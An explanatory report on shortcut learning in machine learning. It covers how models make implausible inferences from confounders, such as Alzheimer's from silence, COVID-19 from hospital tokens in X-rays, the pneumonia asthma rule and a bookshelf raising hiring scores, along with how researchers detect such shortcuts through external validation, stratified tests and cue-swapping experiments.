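# Implausible inferences by machine learning systems: examples and how they are detected

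## What an implausible inference is

A machine learning system makes an implausible inference when it reaches a conclusion that informed people see no good reason to draw from its input. For example, in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) removed all speech from recordings of people describing a picture and trained a model on the remaining silence. The model distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy.

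Some implausible inferences rest on quirks of the data and fail on other data. Others, such as predicting a patient's race from a chest X-ray, have held up in every test so far. An inference that looks strange may therefore be correct, and checking it takes some work.

### How a model comes to use a feature

Most of the systems in this report learn from labelled examples. Their developers collect inputs (recordings, X-rays, paragraphs of text) and pair each one with a label, the right answer for that input. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training runs the examples through the function repeatedly, each time changing the numbers slightly so that the outputs get closer to the labels.

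This procedure does not specify how the model should get the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example, sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The model gets images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so a model that sorts by background will get most of the photographs right, and training will reward it as if it had sorted by the bird.

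A feature is any pattern in the input that a model can use to make its prediction, such as the shape of the bill, the water, or a photographer's signature in the corner. Models often rely on the wrong features partly because those are easier to learn. Steinmann and colleagues report that training tends to favor patterns that are simpler or less noisy, so a model can end up using a clean background instead of a blurred bird. They distinguish patterns that exist in the world, such as water behind waterbirds, from those introduced by how the pictures were gathered, such as a signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures and would be absent from anyone else's collection.

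As a safeguard, developers usually split their data at random, train the model on one part (the training set) and measure its performance on the other (the test set). This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a coincidental pattern throughout the data, because a random split leaves that pattern in both parts.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a simple network on a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can separate them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work well on held-back images from the same source, so a good score on those images doesn't show which rule the network learned.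 When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had been using position.

According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), real test sets also often carry the same misleading correlations as the training data, and scores stay high throughout model selection and evaluation. The 98.9% for silence can therefore be an accurate measurement. Liu and colleagues made sure that no speaker appeared in both the training and test sets, which rules out memorisation of individual speakers but not something odd about the recordings as a whole.

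Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, depends on the proportion of positive cases and the cut-off between a yes and a no. Medical studies often instead report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC from a held-back slice of the same data misses the same problems as any other score from that slice.

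### Strange-looking and spurious

People often confuse whether an inference looks strange to those who know the subject with whether it generalises, which means staying correct on cases from outside the model's training set, including cases from other places and times. The two are independent, and all four combinations occur.

| | Holds up when conditions change | Fails when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
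| **Looks strange** | Sex from a photograph of the retina | Alzheimer's disease from silence |
| **Looks ordinary** | COVID-19 from a list of symptoms | COVID-19 from a voice recording |

The silence result came from the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues grew suspicious because their model did better on it than on any comparable data. They then trained a model on the speech of patients and healthy volunteers and tested it on the *interviewer's* voice alone. It still got the participant's diagnosis right 83.1% of the time. When they filtered out steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell from 98.9% to 63.1%. In a set of Mandarin recordings, silence gave 57.3%, close to guessing, while the participants' speech still gave 73.5%. The Pitt recordings of patients and of healthy people therefore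 probably differ in their background sound. Even if people with dementia pause more, that would not explain the result, because Liu and colleagues joined the silent stretches into one piece and did not use their durations, and because filtering out background noise would not remove a symptom.

The Pitt corpus is not an exception. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested systems on the silence from five other collections of clinical speech and found that they often did as well as on the full recordings. For dysarthria (slurred speech from poor muscle control), one set-up scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That collection has only 15 speakers, so the difference means little. In one Parkinson's collection, the same set-up's score fell from 0.74 to 0.46 without speech, as one would hope.

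Predicting a person's sex from a photograph of the retina seems odd, since eye doctors don't normally judge sex that way. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained to do it. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the work used 175,825 photographs from the UK Biobank health study, and the model reached an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy was 86.5%, but fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. Some of what the model used may well have been peculiar to the UK Biobank photographs, though it kept most of its performance on the others. There is also separate evidence that retinas differ by sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas are on average greener and bluer in the photographs, with a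 more oval optic disc and one of the arteries running closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical model using such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Few researchers had studied sex differences in these photographs before, which probably explains much of why the inference seems strange.

Inferring COVID-19 from a voice recording is an awkward case because it looks reasonable, since the disease affects the airways and a cough is audible. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers that reported some success, 44 with scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results and got an AUC of 0.846, similar to what others had found. But when they compared infected and uninfected people of the same age, gender and reported symptoms,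 the AUC dropped to 0.619.

Many of the volunteers came from the British government's testing programme, where most people took a test because they already felt ill. Having symptoms was therefore much more strongly correlated with having the virus among the volunteers (0.66) than in the general population (an estimated 0.15). A model could score well by detecting whether a person sounded unwell, whatever the cause. Coppock and colleagues treat the symptoms as a confounder, a third factor that creates a link between the input and the answer because it is related to both.

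The fourth case comes from the same study. On a test set made to resemble the general population, a model that used only symptoms, age and gender reached an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.733 for the audio model. On recordings that another group had gathered, the AUCs were 0.81 for symptoms and 0.68 for audio. The audio model therefore has some predictive value, but it is an indirect and slightly less accurate substitute for asking people how they feel. Whether to call that "spurious" depends on the model's purpose. Authors disagree about the word, but they usually mean a statistical link between a feature and the answer that one should not rely on for the task.

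When something about silence bothers medical researchers, they at least look into it. A result that fits expectations can appear in dozens of papers before anyone checks it.

### The horse who could do sums

The standard example of how to check an implausible inference is more than a century old. In Berlin, a retired mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten spent four years teaching a horse, Hans, to count, calculate and spell. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, often for strangers and in von Osten's absence. In September 1904 thirteen people, including a circus manager and the director of the city's zoo, examined him and signed a report, which Pfungst (1911) reprints in *Clever Hans*. They concluded that there were no tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and they called for a proper investigation. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, but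 the signatories had not claimed that.

The commission had also come close to the answer. In five trials, one man gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked Hans to do a calculation with it. Hans mostly tapped the original number back. In its records, the commission partly attributed this to a badly worded request.

Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist at the University of Berlin, tested the same idea thoroughly that autumn. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans got 98% of 42 trials right when the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no person knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the questioners knew the sum, he got 29 of 31.

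So Hans was getting the answers from people. Pfungst next fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Since he wore the blinders in both conditions, discomfort could not explain the failures. After much watching, Pfungst found the signal. Without knowing it, questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount at the right number, which stopped it.

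He then used this finding to produce wrong answers. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials had the same result.

Almost the same method works for machines, where the tester changes the suspected cue and leaves the task as it was. A card with an 8 on it is just as easy to read whether or not the man beside it knows the number, so a horse that can read should do equally well both times. The trial with 3 and 4 goes further because the cue points to a wrong answer, which shows whether the horse follows the cue or the card. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this method to robots that act on a verbal instruction and a camera image. During training, each task is paired with an irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue instead of the one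 in the instruction.

Pfungst's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether the horse, Hans, had looked around them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see anybody. A test that hides a cue is reliable only to the extent that the cue is actually hidden.

### Shortcut learning, and the kinds of evidence

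This behaviour in machines is now generally called *shortcut learning*, a name that goes back to the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. The paper brought together failures that researchers had described separately, under labels such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Image models of the time, for example, recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues compared this to a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, though their eyes were barely equipped for it, and turned out to be smelling the paint. They also adopted an old caution from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result.

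They also conceded that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no single formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use. In plainer terms, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the data at hand but fails when conditions change in ways that matter for the intended use. Either way, the definition refers to conditions outside the training data, so nobody can identify a shortcut from a test score.

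The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and some kinds are much stronger than others. Reports from doctors, journalists and users establish that a system went wrong in a particular case, but give little indication of how often this happens. External validation tests whether a model still performs well on data from a different source than its training data. When it doesn't, the cause usually remains unclear, because the equipment, the patients and the frequency of the disease have all changed at once. Stratified tests, like the one Coppock and colleagues ran within groups of people with the same symptoms, can remove the effect of a confounder only if someone has recorded it.

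Experiments like Pfungst's come closest to identifying the cue, but only if someone has already thought of it. Other methods help suggest possible cues. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, lists two of them alongside direct testing for shortcuts: heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, and counterfactual images, which are copies changed in one respect to see whether the prediction changes. Audits search whole datasets for suspect patterns before anyone has noticed a failure. Mathematical theory instead addresses how far data from a single source could settle the question, however much of it there is.

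## Cases noticed by doctors, reporters and the public

People usually first notice an implausible inference when they see an answer and think it can't be right. Who can notice one depends on how much of the system they can see. Someone who can read a model's rules may find an odd rule before anybody acts on it. People affected by a commercial product see only its output, and often only once.

### The asthma rule

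In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers that people cannot interpret. On one dataset, the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method based on a weighted sum of the features.

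The project also tried a method that produces a list of if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This is medically backwards, since asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without hospital care.

The rule nevertheless described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The patient features covered medical history, examination, laboratory tests and X-ray findings, but not the treatment that followed, so asthma became a proxy for intensive care.

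A hospital that acted on the prediction would have sent home the patients whom intensive care was keeping alive. Testing the model at a second hospital probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because doctors there would also have treated asthmatic patients urgently and the prediction would have been accurate again. The pattern stops holding only when hospitals start using the model to decide who gets treated, and it may continue to hold when the model is used for other purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for health insurers, who need to forecast outcomes under the care that patients actually get.

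The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. If the rule method had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it from the same data. The researchers could have fixed that problem, for instance by deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy is protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

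Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients of whom 10.86% had died, and trained a type of model meant to be both accurate and readable. It has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $p$ is the patient's chance of dying and $x_j$ is the value of one feature, such as temperature. Each $f_j$ is a curve that anyone can look at on its own, and the last sum covers ten pairs of features that matter in combination. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the starting point, about −2.2 for a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises 10% to about 23%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers it to about 8%.

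This model's output is much easier to read than that of random forests, and on these data it also performed slightly better, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846. Logistic regression reached 0.843. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, but a doctor could delete it or redraw it to show a higher one.

### Crisps and a bald head

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told Griffin (2025, *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that he had eaten some Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Within minutes, police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the bag. Omnilert, a system that scans the district's security cameras for weapons, had flagged the bag as a possible gun.

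The district's safety staff had caught the mistake within two minutes. According to the timeline in Particle News' *Baltimore County orders retraining after AI gun alert misreads Doritos*, the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and staff cancelled it by 7:06. The principal reported the alert at 7:17, and the police arrived around 7:23. Security Sales & Integration, in *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, reports that the principal did not know about the cancellation. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, describe county officials asking how the student could still have ended up in handcuffs. The remedies focused on staff. The Baltimore Banner reported that the schools wanted staff retraining, and in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Commitment to School Safety* (2025) the district and the police promised further steps to make sure staff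 understood the procedures.

A spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the system's error on the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company declined to release the image.

It is also unclear whether this was a single misperception or a consistent error. The asthma pattern applied to every asthmatic patient in the data, but the crisp bag may have looked like a gun only in one frame, at one angle and in bad light. Finding out would require testing the system on many pictures of people holding crisp bags in varied light and counting the alerts. Gwilliam (2025), in *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*, reports a second false alarm on 7 November, when an alert from the same system led police to search Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Two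 alarms in three weeks are hard to interpret without knowing how much video the system analyses. The district has over 7,000 cameras. If each one filmed for ten hours on 180 days a year, that would be 12.6 million hours of video. Two alarms that brought out the police could come from a system that almost never errs, or from one that errs every day but whose false alerts staff nearly always cancel in time.

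Missed guns are even harder to count, because nobody reports a gun that a student carries past a detector and takes home again. This March, Education Week (2026) described the Kenwood incident and also a student in Dallas who walked through metal detectors with a gun in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day. The school police attributed that failure to human error, and people learned of it because he fired the gun.

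In October 2020, when Covid rules kept fans out of the stadium, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed its match against Ayr United from an unmanned camera made by the company Pixellot. Software was supposed to keep the camera pointed at the ball, but it intermittently followed the bald head of the linesman, John McCrossan, as STV News reported in *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020). Viewers complained on social media, and Pixellot confirmed that it knew about the "issue with linesman" and was working on it.

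The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* adds that the ball was light-coloured and that the autumn sun was reflecting off McCrossan's head. Because the error recurred throughout the match, it seems more likely than the crisp bag error to come from a rule, perhaps that something small, round and bright is probably the ball. Some fans demanded that bald officials wear hats or wigs, which would have been a fair test of whether the system used such a rule.

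Accounts differ on how bad the problem was. One viewer claimed to have seen the ball for only half the match, while the league, which had arranged the broadcast, described "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". Neither account is a measurement, though the recording could have settled the disagreement.

### The bookshelf

Unlike Allen and the football fans, reporters can run the system again with one thing changed. In 2021 Bayerischer Rundfunk, the public broadcaster in Bavaria, tested software from the Munich start-up Retorio that produces a personality profile from a video of a job applicant. The developers say the software analyses voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. It scores applicants on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

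Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the journalists made several hundred clips. For some, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For others, video producers altered existing recordings of a varied group of people. Both methods changed one factor at a time, so any consistent difference in the scores had to come from that factor.

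Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* lists several considerable differences. The actress scored as less conscientious with glasses and much less neurotic with a headscarf. Another applicant scored as much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic with a bookshelf or a picture behind him than with a plain wall. Darkening the video of a Black woman lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changing the sound had little effect, which is odd because the product is supposed to analyse the voice.

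Retorio replied that such things count in the assessment "just like in a normal job interview". If the company trained its model on people's impressions of applicants, and people think better of someone in front of a bookshelf, the model may predict those impressions quite accurately. But as with the asthma rule, an accurate prediction may not be about what the user needs to know. An employer who buys a personality test wants to know about the applicant, whose conscientiousness doesn't depend on the background.

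*Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022) cites a similar problem with another hiring product, made by the company myInterview. Journalists at MIT Technology Review tested its assessment and found that taking it in a different language changed the personality result.

Bayerischer Rundfunk used the same approach on four commercial systems that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. A male reporter, Maximilian Osenstätter, stood bare-chested in front of a camera, and two of the four systems gave him a low score. When he put on a black bra, which covered more of him, the same two systems rated the video as very suggestive. The journalists concluded that the systems had learned from their training examples to score anyone in a bra this way. They couldn't inspect those examples, but the inference is fairly safe. They also ran more than 3,000 pictures through the systems, which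 rated women as suggestive more often than men. This larger test gives an idea of how widespread the problem is, which the test with one reporter does not.

### The tanks

The most famous case, in which the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, probably never happened. In the story, the network classified every photograph correctly, including those the researchers had held back from training, but failed completely on a new set. Eventually someone noticed that the network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one.

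Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of retellings of the tank story and found that nearly every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. In many versions, the tanks were photographed on the cloudy day. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in 2011 in which the two rolls of film had developed differently and the weather played no part. None of the versions leads back to a report or a named researcher. jefftk, in *Detecting Tanks*, searched separately and found a report on a widely used dataset that looked like a possible source, but had to rule it out because Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had already published the story in 1992. They called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he told the story in his own book the same year.

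Gwern traces the tank story to a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on training a network to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin had objected that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He didn't claim that anyone confirmed his explanation.

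In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N.C. Randall, did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method first reduced each photograph to something like an outline, which removed the overall brightness, so the system probably couldn't have relied on the weather. Gwern suggests that Fredkin was objecting to this work, that people repeated his objection until it was mistaken for a finding, and that the secrecy kept anyone from correcting them. Nobody can confirm every step, but this account fits the records, and there are no records of the events in the usual story.

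Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, knew the tank story and still made a similar mistake. He had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box at a time and therefore one class at a time. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. A heat map revealed this, as one later did for a horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag.

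New legends about such errors are still forming. A 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. By the following year, a writer had described it as a network that learned the wrong thing by accident.

The tank story is misleading even as a parable, because its network visibly fails on the next set of photographs, while the asthma rule would have kept passing tests on new cases.

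### Errors that look normal

In the readable 2015 model of the pneumonia data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, as asthma did. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation, that these patients get care earlier and more aggressively. The researchers of the 1990s had missed both patterns, although they were looking for dangerous rules in a readable list. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule method hadn't produced any rules about chest pain or heart disease, but that the neural network had probably learned those patterns as well.

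Other oddities show up in the model's full risk curve for age but would have been nearly impossible to spot from individual predictions. The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may reflect retirement, which changes people's insurance and how active they are. For the second, they suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump is an accident of the model. A doctor who saw a slightly raised risk for a 67-year-old would have no reason to object, because older patients do die of pneumonia more often.

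Gwern infers from the shortage of good stories that biased datasets do not often make deployed systems useless. If they did, people would have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need to repeat a fictional story about tanks. Gwern also expects the problem to limit itself, because the errors a system makes in use can become new training examples. This is reasonable for the football camera, because anyone can see that a linesman's head is not the ball. It is much less convincing for hiring, because an applicant rejected over a plain wall never learns why, and the employer never finds out how that person would have done the work, so nobody can identify the error and use it for training.

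## Predictions that failed on new hospitals and patient groups

Caruana and colleagues could spot the odd jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86 because their model was readable. Most models are not, but researchers can still test one on different patients to see whether its performance holds up. This can reveal problems in a model even when its individual answers all look normal.

In external validation, researchers test a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. They compare this external score with the model's internal score, which comes from held-out patients at the hospital that did supply the data. If the model relies on something peculiar to that hospital, its external score should be lower.

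Researchers can run a stratified test with data from one hospital. They choose a suspected confounder, such as age or scanner type, group the test patients by it, and score the model within each group. Patients in a group share the same value, so the model can't use the confounder to tell them apart.

### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 30% of the patients at A and 1% of those at B have pneumonia. A model has learned to recognise only which hospital an X-ray comes from. It gives every patient at A a score of 0.30 and every patient at B 0.01.

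Together the hospitals have 310 patients with pneumonia and 1,690 without, which makes 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. In 300 × 990 = 297,000 of these, the sick patient is at A and the healthy one at B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 10 × 700 = 7,000 it is the other way round and the model is wrong. In the remaining 219,900 pairs both patients are at the same hospital and have the same score. The AUC counts a tie as half a success, so

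$$\text{AUC} = \frac{297{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 219{,}900}{523{,}900} \approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Anyone who saw only the AUC for both hospitals combined would think that the model had learned something about lungs.

The 0.78 is correct, because a patient at A is thirty times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient at B. But the doctors at A already know which hospital their patients are in, and they need help identifying which of those patients have pneumonia.

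### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. As far as they knew, nobody had checked whether neural networks that read X-rays still worked at other hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

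A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the same two places. Among the Mount Sinai patients alone it reached 0.805, among the NIH patients 0.733, and in Indiana 0.815. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, without looking at the X-rays at all, gave 0.861. (This is higher than the 0.78 above mainly because the NIH supplied many more images than Mount Sinai, so most of the healthy patients were at the low-risk hospital.)

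The network may have been decent by the standards of the time. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on only one of the two hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756, so pooling the data did no obvious harm there. But the 0.931 made the network look much better at finding pneumonia than it was. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

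Zech and colleagues then varied the suspected cause directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
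| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on patients from the same two hospitals, but they did no better on patients from Indiana. This is good evidence for what caused the drop in performance, and external validation alone would not have provided it.

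Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the token's style varied between hospitals. But cropping out the tokens would not have made the hospital much harder to identify. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

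A model trained for use in only one hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

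### COVID-19 from two collections of X-rays

Mount Sinai and the NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia. But in the first months of the pandemic, many developers trained models to detect COVID-19 on data in which all the infected patients came from one collection and all the uninfected patients came from another. A model could then get every answer right by recognising which collection a patient came from. Testing the model on each collection separately could not reveal this, because neither collection had both infected and uninfected patients to compare.

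DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a model for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). They used 112,120 X-rays from the NIH for uninfected patients, and 408 that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites for infected patients. The model did very well on held-back images from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain.

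DeGrave and colleagues expected the Spanish data to be safer to train on, because the infected and uninfected patients came from the same region and one research team had published both collections. But models trained on the Spanish data also did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset. The uninfected patients all came from one hospital and the infected patients from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

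DeGrave and colleagues tested some other possible causes of the drop. Simpler models, which people sometimes expect to be less prone to shortcuts, did no better. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since published X-rays tend to show obvious damage, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

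The researchers then looked for the cues. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the text that marks left and right. When the researchers swapped this text between the images of one infected and one uninfected patient, the model's odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the infected patient fell by a factor of nearly 300. Hardly any of 1,000 random swaps of equally large patches had as much effect. Infected patients also tended to have their shoulders at the very top of the image, and moving an uninfected patient's shoulders there multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

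Unlike the misleading background noise in the Alzheimer's recordings, some of these cues also work elsewhere. Patient positioning differed between infected and uninfected people in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also detect a patient's sex at new hospitals, so if more men than women are infected everywhere, a model can use sex to help predict infection everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease. This is an estimate, because they didn't measure how much the models gained from the cues that carry over. They also warn that a model can pass external validation because the new hospital has the same confounder as the old one, and this warning doesn't depend on the estimate.

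Zech and colleagues give an example of a flawed model that would probably pass external validation at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. A model that diagnosed collapsed lungs by detecting these tubes would do well wherever doctors use them, but in an emergency department it would miss patients who had not been treated yet. Like the asthma rule, it would be dangerous to use even though it was accurate on the records. Passing external validation is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the case for taking predictions of race from X-rays seriously also rests on other tests.

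Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search of four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for giveaway differences in sharpness and contrast. The search found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. However, it covered only these cues, and the Spanish data had also looked like a careful choice.

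The faulty models probably harmed few patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science department where DeGrave worked, several hospitals installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, possibly just for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Mutations from pictures of tissue

Cancer doctors choose some drugs according to a tumour's biomarkers, which are measurable properties such as a gene mutation. Finding biomarkers usually takes a molecular test. Pathologists also examine thin, stained slices of the tumour under a microscope, and researchers have trained many models to predict biomarkers from images of these slices, which would be quicker and cheaper. Mutations can't be seen under an ordinary microscope, so it is surprising that this works at all, but they can change how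 cells grow and how tissue is organised, and so may well leave visible traces.

In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest check so far of what these models rely on, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. In each dataset, they worked out which biomarkers tend to occur together and which tend to exclude each other. They then trained models to predict one biomarker and measured the AUC separately among patients with the same status for another. They also grouped patients by total number of mutations and by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. In most of these groups, the AUC was lower than for all patients together, often much lower.

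Colorectal tumours with mutations in the gene BRAF often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model trained to detect either one can therefore do well by detecting the other. When Dawood and colleagues looked only at patients with the same MSI status, the BRAF models' AUC dropped substantially. The MSI models' AUC also dropped substantially among patients with the same BRAF status. In The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026), Kim Branson, a co-author of the study who heads AI at the drug company GSK, compares this kind of prediction to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas.

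The mix-up matters because the treatments differ. MSI is a reason to give drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, while the most common BRAF mutation calls for drugs that block the mutated protein. A model that confuses the two could have an excellent AUC and still point to the wrong drug for patients who have only one of them.

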